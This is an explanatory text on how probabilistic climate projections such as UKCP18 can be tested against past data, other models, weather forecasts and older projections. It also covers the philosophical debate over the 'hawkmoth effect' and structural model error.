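Another change dealt with impossible rainfall projections. If the model projects 70 per cent less summer rain and the statistical error is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, there is a 7 per cent chance that rainfall will drop by more than 100 per cent. The original UKCP18 calculation produced some results like this, which the team had to truncate. Working with the logarithm of rainfall prevents them but can exaggerate the opposite extreme. In 2009, using logarithms had implied a real chance of large increases in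 snowfall that no model run supported, so the team published no snowfall probabilities. According to the Met Office's *UKCP18 Probabilistic Update Report* (2022), the revised method combines the original and logarithmic calculations, which makes the projections of both very dry and very wet outcomes more credible.

A planner who had used the 2018 figures for an extremely dry summer would have had reason to check them again, even though the climate models had not changed. Both corrections improve the statistics applied to the model runs, so if all the models have too little blocking over Europe, the revised probabilities will still reflect that error.

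## Testing a forecast before its outcome is known

Researchers can test the method behind a forecast for the 2080s now by checking its other predictions against past observations, other models' simulations and next week's weather. They can also compare some older projections with observations from the years they predicted. Each of these checks can reveal faults that the others miss.

### Would the method have expected the past?

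A forecaster who has chosen a prior for the parameters, a past discrepancy and a measurement error has also, in effect, predicted the past. Rougier recommends working out that prediction and comparing it with the record. In the notation used earlier, the distribution of an observation z before anyone looks at the record is

p(z) = Σ p(x) N(z; g_h(x), σ_h² + σ_e²).

The forecast distribution is an average of bell curves, one centred on the model's output at each setting and weighted by that setting's prior probability. The forecaster then calculates the probability, under this distribution, of a value no higher than the one observed. A result close to 0 or 1 means the observation lies in a tail, so either the model is worse than the forecaster thought or something unlikely has happened.

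In the earlier example with three model versions, the simulated past warming was 0.6, 0.8 or 1.0 °C, and the discrepancy and measurement error had a combined standard deviation of 0.21 °C. The forecast probability of warming no higher than the observed 0.85 °C is 57 per cent, which is unremarkable. If the observed warming had been 1.5 °C, the probability would have been 99.7 per cent, and the forecaster would have had to reconsider the forecast.

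One observation is a weak test, though. A forecaster who leaves out the discrepancy gets 61 per cent for the same observation, which is just as unremarkable. Both forecasts therefore pass, yet the one without a discrepancy gave a 2 per cent chance of more than 4 °C of future warming, and the one with a discrepancy gave 27 per cent.

More observations help, and Rougier suggests grouping them by type, place or time to find where a problem lies. Suppose a forecaster checks 20 temperatures and 20 rainfall totals. If the stated distributions are right, about two of the 40 should fall outside their central 95 per cent ranges. If seven do, and six are rainfall totals, the forecaster has probably trusted the model's rainfall too much. Correlations make the count harder to interpret, because one error shared across a region can push many of its observations outside their ranges together.

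It is less clear what to do after a failure. The obvious response is to increase the rainfall discrepancy until the observations look normal, then use the same observations to weight the parameter settings. Strict statisticians call this double-counting, because the data have already shaped opinions that the forecaster was supposed to hold before seeing them. Rougier would allow it within limits. A forecaster who was unsure of the discrepancy could have given its size a probability distribution and updated that with the observations, and adjusting the size by hand is an informal version of this update.

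However, the adjustment must be coarse. If the forecaster doubles one standard deviation shared by all 20 rainfall totals, only a single number changes, and the forecaster can still test that change against the totals. With a separate standard deviation for each total, the forecaster could make every total look unsurprising, whatever is wrong with the model. When no sensible discrepancy removes the surprise, Rougier suspects a more basic fault, such as the assumption of a Gaussian distribution. Taking logarithms may then help with small quantities that can't be negative, and a similar transformation may help with proportions such as cloud cover.

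Holding back part of the record avoids fitting and testing a forecast on the same data, but the held-back data are less independent than they seem. Suppose a model is 1 °C too cold every year. A forecaster who learns this from the years before 1990 can correct the later years almost perfectly. This success shows that the error was steady over a few decades of modest warming, but it is only weak evidence that the error will stay steady after another 3 °C. The model's developers may also have tuned it to the years the forecaster held back.

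### Another model as the truth

Researchers can test a forecasting method before observations of the future exist by using climate models' simulations, which continue to 2100. They take one model out of a multi-model ensemble and treat its simulated past as the observed record. They then use the remaining models to forecast its future and check whether the forecast interval contains the value it simulated. They repeat this for each model in turn. If the method's 90 per cent intervals are the right width, about nine in ten should contain the simulated value.

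A method by Sansom, Stephenson and Bracegirdle (2017), in *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations*, shows what there is to test. They combined 13 climate models to forecast winter temperatures in the Arctic for 2069–2099. A model's present Arctic temperature is related to how much it warms, because sea ice affects both. They described the relationship with a straight line:

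expected future temperature = μ_F + β(X_H − μ_H),

where X_H is a model's average temperature for 1975–2005, and μ_H and μ_F are the averages for the whole ensemble in the two periods. If β is 1, a model's present temperature has no bearing on how much it warms. If β is 0.6, a model that is now 5 °C warmer than the average will be only 3 °C warmer later, so it warms by 2 °C less than the others.

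Putting the observed temperature into this line gives a forecast for the real Arctic. Sansom and colleagues found that this lowered the projected warming by more than 2 °C in some regions and reduced the uncertainty by up to 30 per cent. To test the method, a researcher would estimate β from 12 models, use the thirteenth model's present temperature to forecast its future, and check whether the forecast interval contains that model's own projection.

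The researcher should compare the forecast with a single run of the thirteenth model, because the real climate will also happen only once. Averaging several runs would remove most of the chance variation and make the test too easy. Sansom and colleagues had nine future runs of one model but only one each of several others. They show that ignoring this chance variation can bias a projection.

Thirteen trials are too few to distinguish reliably between accurate intervals and overconfident ones. A method with accurate 90 per cent intervals has a 13 per cent chance of capturing the answer in 10 or fewer trials, while a method whose 90 per cent intervals contain the answer only 70 per cent of the time has a 20 per cent chance of capturing it in at least 11. The trials also aren't independent, because some of the models share code, and a model is easier to predict when another that shares its code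 is still in the ensemble.

The test also depends on an assumption about how models relate to the real world. Sansom and colleagues describe two common ones. Under "truth plus error", each model is the real climate plus its own error, so the average becomes more precise with every model added. Under the "exchangeable" assumption, the real climate is like one more model from the same collection and could lie anywhere within the models' spread.

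Suppose each model's individual error has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The first assumption then gives a 90 per cent interval of about ±0.2 °C around the average of the models, and the second gives about ±0.85 °C. The table shows how often each interval would contain the right answer. The last column adds an error common to all the models, with a standard deviation of 1 °C.

| Interval | Contains a held-out model | Contains the real climate, no shared error | Contains the real climate, with shared error |
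| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth plus error | 35% | 90% | 18% |
| Exchangeable | 90% | almost 100% | 60% |

The test would reject the narrow interval even if the models shared no error and the interval were exactly right. It would pass the wide interval whether or not the models shared an error, because a shared error cancels out when researchers compare one model with another. The test helps find statistical mistakes and intervals that are too narrow even for the disagreements between models, but it can't show how far all the models are from the real climate.

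Sansom and colleagues expect the models to share some error, since every modelling centre works from the same limited knowledge and with similar computers. Their method therefore includes a separate term for this shared error, but comparisons among the models can't determine its size. They also cite a 2010 study by Andreas Weigel and colleagues, which found that weighting models by the wrong measure of skill can make projections less reliable than weighting them equally. A forecaster can use the test to check whether a proposed set of weights at least improves forecasts of other models.

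### Next week's weather

Short weather forecasts can be tested against real observations, and they provide many more cases. The standard error of a 90 per cent success rate is about 1 percentage point with 1,000 independent forecasts, compared with 8 points with 13 models.

Tests made before the outcome is known can also reveal structural errors. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017) point out in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* that meteorologists attribute most of the growth of error in weather forecasts to faults in the models, which is one reason forecasts have improved so quickly. For Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the European centre's ensemble predicted landfall near New York 7 to 10 days ahead, while an American ensemble predicted that the storm would head out to sea. The differences between the two models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting state.

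A test of this kind revealed unrealistic convection in a low-entrainment version of a model that had passed a comparison with average climate. Modellers can use such tests to screen a large ensemble with little computing time, discarding settings that do badly over a few days before running the rest for several decades.

Screening versions of a climate model by their short weather forecasts works only if errors over a few days are related to errors over decades. Modellers can check this by running some of the same versions for both periods. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.7 across versions, the short-term errors explain about half of the variance in the long-term errors, and a version that forecasts the weather poorly is a doubtful choice for a climate projection. If the correlation is near zero, the screening removes versions for no good reason.

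The link is most plausible for fast processes such as clouds and rain. Sea ice, deep ocean currents and soil carbon hardly change in five days, so a model could represent them badly and still forecast the weather well. The forecasts also start from today's climate, so they test the model only under current conditions.

### Projections that have come due

Old projections can be compared with the climate change that followed. This is the only one of the checks in which a climate projection came before its outcome, so nobody could have tuned the projection to match the observations.

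A projection can be wrong because it assumed the wrong emissions or because its model responds wrongly to them, and the comparison has to separate these two errors. Suppose a projection made 30 years ago gave 0.90 °C of warming from an increase of 1.5 watts per square metre in the forcing. The forcing actually rose by 1.2 watts per square metre and the planet warmed by 0.75 °C, so the projection was 0.15 °C too high. But the model warmed by 0.60 °C for each watt per square metre and the real climate by 0.63 °C, so the model's response was about right and the error came from the assumed emissions. A projection can also come close to the observed warming even though its model warms too much, if the emissions it assumed were too low.

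Chance variation limits what one comparison can establish. If it gives the observed warming a standard deviation of 0.1 °C, the real response could lie between about 0.46 and 0.79 °C per watt per square metre, and many models would pass the test. Very high climate sensitivities are especially hard to rule out this way, because much of the extra warming they imply takes more than 30 years to appear.

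Accurate projections of global temperature don't imply accurate projections of rainfall in a particular river basin, where the models are less reliable. The models behind the old projections were also simpler than today's, and the developers of newer models already know what happened in the decades those projections covered. The success of the old projections therefore supports the general approach more than it supports any current model.

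### Why passing every test is not enough

The forecast for a much warmer climate depends on σ_f, the standard deviation of the future discrepancy, and ρ, the correlation between the past and future discrepancies. Neither appears in the formula for p(z), so changing them by any amount does not affect the results of checks against past observations.

In the three-version example, σ_f was 0.5 °C and the chance of more than 5 °C of warming was about 1 per cent. Doubling σ_f to 1 °C raises that chance to 5 per cent. This is a large difference for a planner whose dam would fail at 5 °C, and no comparison with the past could show which figure is better.

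The other tests help only indirectly. Other models can show that model structure affects predictions of a warm climate, but they may all leave out the same process. Weather forecasts and old projections can be checked against the real climate, but only under conditions similar to today's. Forecasters have to assume that the errors will continue in some known way, and a process that starts only at higher temperatures would make that assumption false.

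Nabergall and colleagues mention one such process, the reactions on the surfaces of polar stratospheric clouds that destroy ozone once industrial chlorofluorocarbons are present. A model without those reactions could have matched the ozone record from before these chemicals came into use, but it would still have missed the ozone hole. Running it from different starting states would not have helped.

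Rougier advises keeping the future discrepancy consistent with the past one, which narrows the range of defensible choices. The forecaster still relies on physical understanding to choose within that range, and anyone using the forecast should ask to see the reasoning.

### Can a tiny structural error ruin a forecast?

Some philosophers think the problem is more serious. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues argue in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) that if a nonlinear model has even the slightest structural error, nobody can rely on its probabilities for decisions. Every climate model is nonlinear, meaning that its output isn't simply proportional to its inputs. Frigg also led the criticism of UKCP09, and the paper names those projections as a case where the problem matters.

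They make the argument with a story about fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice, the Freshman, predicts next week's value from this week's with a standard equation called the logistic map:

next r = 4r(1 − r).

A demon knows the true equation, which is slightly different:

next r = (1 − ε) × 4r(1 − r) + (16ε/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³), with ε = 0.1.

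The second equation looks much more complicated, but it simplifies. If y is the Freshman's prediction for next week, the true value is

y − 0.02y(1 − y).

The Freshman is therefore never wrong by more than 0.005 over one week. On a graph, the two curves are hard to tell apart.

The Freshman doesn't know the exact number of fish, so he starts with 1,024 possible values close to the true one and applies the equation to each. Frigg and colleagues did the same with the true equation and compared the two distributions. The distributions overlapped fairly well after two weeks and after four, but not at all after eight. By then the Freshman was giving high probabilities to numbers of fish that had no chance of occurring, and near-zero probabilities to the numbers that did occur.

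The starting point wasn't specially chosen. Frigg and colleagues repeated the experiment from 2,048 random starting points, and the Freshman's eight-week probabilities were close to the right ones in only about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as bad as in the first experiment.

The map is chaotic, and small differences double each week on average. An error of 0.005 grows to 0.08 in four weeks, and at that rate it would exceed the whole range from 0 to 1 after eight. Uncertainty about the starting value grows in the same way. The Freshman accounts for it by using many starting values, but the forecast doesn't account for the error in the equation.

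Even the four-week forecasts are poor. In the story, the Freshman then opens a casino and offers odds based on them. Nine gamblers arrive with £1,000 each and no knowledge of fish. Each bets a tenth of their money every round on outcomes whose stated probability lies in a certain band, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine have at least £10,000. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran it from each of the 2,048 starting points. Most of the casinos went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted more than 40.

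Frigg and colleagues suggest giving up strict probabilities. If the casino never assigns any outcome a value below 0.2, none of the nine gamblers makes a profit. These values are no longer probabilities, because those for an event and its opposite can add up to more than 1, as 0.95 and 0.2 do. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how planners should make decisions with such numbers.

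### From the pond to the climate

This problem is called the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect. A small change in the model leads to a large change later, as a small change in the starting state does in the butterfly effect. *Climate modelling and structural stability* notes that "sensitive dependence" needs a precise definition in both cases, and much of the dispute is about that definition.

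Frigg and colleagues use the mathematics of structural stability to argue that the pond isn't a special case. Roughly, a system is structurally stable if every small enough change to its equations changes its trajectories only slightly and preserves their overall pattern. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale showed that some systems have no structurally stable system near them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction should first show that it is structurally stable. They give plausibility arguments that the forecasts of similar models will generally drift apart, but admit that they know of no rigorous proof.

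In *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, Winsberg responds to the claim about the burden of proof. He argues that the case against climate models is an argument by analogy, and that differences between the pond and much of climate modelling limit its force.

Nabergall and colleagues point out that a model that isn't structurally stable has at least one different kind of model arbitrarily close to it, but most nearby models may still behave similarly, and any differences may be small or slow to appear. Astronomers predict the solar system extremely well even though it isn't structurally stable. Smale's theorem doesn't show that unstable systems are common either, because it concerns which systems have others nearby, not how probable they are. Similarly, fractions lie arbitrarily close to every number on a line, but a number picked at random from the line has zero probability of being a fraction.

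They add that the usual definition doesn't apply to the logistic map. The definition requires that each state could have come from only one earlier state, but in the pond both 0.3 and 0.7 lead to 0.84. Without that requirement, even the straight-line equation "next r = 3r" is structurally unstable, so nonlinearity can't be the cause of the trouble. These objections are convincing, and they remove the general mathematical support for the hawkmoth effect.

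Their objection to the example itself is weaker. They doubt that the Freshman's model is really close to the true one. They prove that any bounded function, multiplied by a small enough number, can be added to a model without changing its one-step predictions much, so two equations can be close by this measure and still have very different slopes, or peaks in different places. But the simplified formula shows that these two models are close in both respects. Their curves peak at the same place and height, and their slopes, which run from −4 to 4, differ by at most 0.08.

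Nabergall and colleagues also call the example highly atypical. This seems doubtful for the week 8 forecast, because the map doubles small differences every week, so most persistent errors of this size would probably make the forecast similarly worse. The pond is a reasonable analogy for a weather forecast that extends a little too far ahead.

A climate projection concerns averages and frequencies over decades rather than the state of the atmosphere on a particular day. In Frigg and colleagues' own results, the Freshman's distribution and the true one had both spread out by weeks 16 and 32, and they looked similar again. The wrong equation could therefore have given a fairly good estimate of how often the pond would be nearly full over the next ten years.

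Frigg and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say there is no reason to expect that two similar models will always have similar long-run distributions. They also point out that the real climate has no fixed long-run distribution, because the forcing keeps changing.

### What each side has to assume

Frigg and colleagues' lesson from the pond applies to a climate projection only if long-run averages, and not just individual trajectories, are very sensitive to small errors in the equations. The evidence is mixed. Nabergall and colleagues report that modellers usually see little change in the simulated climate after small alterations such as tuning. But they also list exceptions, including models with similar ocean mixing that make opposite predictions about whether the Atlantic circulation will collapse. In de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth's small climate model, changing one parameter by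 an eighth replaced chaotic behaviour with a regular cycle.

The argument by Frigg and colleagues also depends on a forecaster who, like the Freshman, makes no allowance for structural error, which amounts to setting the discrepancy to zero. Suppose the Freshman knew that the equation could be wrong by up to 0.005 and added a random error of that size every week. These errors would double each week, and by week 8 the forecast would cover most of the range. It would be nearly useless, but no gambler could exploit it for long. Frigg and colleagues themselves write that "becoming uninformative and being misleading are very different vices."

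They consider a forecaster who spreads probability over many models, but they object, much as Stainforth does, that nobody can define or measure the space of possible models. A discrepancy avoids this difficulty because the forecaster gives probabilities to errors in the output and doesn't need a list of models. The forecaster still needs to know roughly how large the errors are and how they grow, which is easy to work out in the pond but which no test can check for a climate 4 °C warmer than today's.

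The critics want researchers to judge each model and each use of it on the empirical evidence, which is sensible where evidence exists. For a climate that has never occurred, they too have to assume something, namely that the quantities in the forecast will keep changing smoothly with the model's equations. Nabergall and colleagues accept that the probabilities may not be realistic for a much warmer planet, because a process missing from the model might appear only at higher temperatures.

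Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail. They claim that if a model's dynamics are structurally unstable, structural error limits, in principle, its ability to produce probabilities that planners can use. This is narrower than the 2014 claim, which covered every nonlinear model with the slightest error. A limit in principle may also be too remote to affect a particular decision.

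In practice, the two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nabergall and colleagues agree that even the best climate models are unsuitable for some of the projections that policy depends on, particularly regional ones. They blame large, known faults, such as coarse grids and poorly understood processes. That explanation seems better, since HadSM3's known errors would require a substantial discrepancy term even if tiny errors never mattered.

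### Questions to ask about a forecast

Rougier ended his 2007 paper with questions for policymakers to put to climate scientists, and for scientists to put to one another. They apply to almost any forecast from a computer model, and the tests above make some of them more specific:

- **Whose probability is it?** Why should a planner trust this person's figure more than another scientist's?
- **How accurate are the observations?** If they contain errors, how did the forecaster estimate their size?
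- **Which parameter settings did the forecaster consider plausible?** Does the forecast treat extreme values as being as likely as central ones, and would the forecaster defend that?
- **How wrong could the model be at its best setting?** What is the evidence for the figure used for the future, and how much does the answer change if that figure doubles?
- **Which tests has the forecast passed?** Did the forecaster adjust anything after seeing the data? How many independent cases were there, and did any of them involve the real world under changed conditions?
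- **How accurate is the calculation?** How far might the probability move if the forecaster could afford ten times as many runs?
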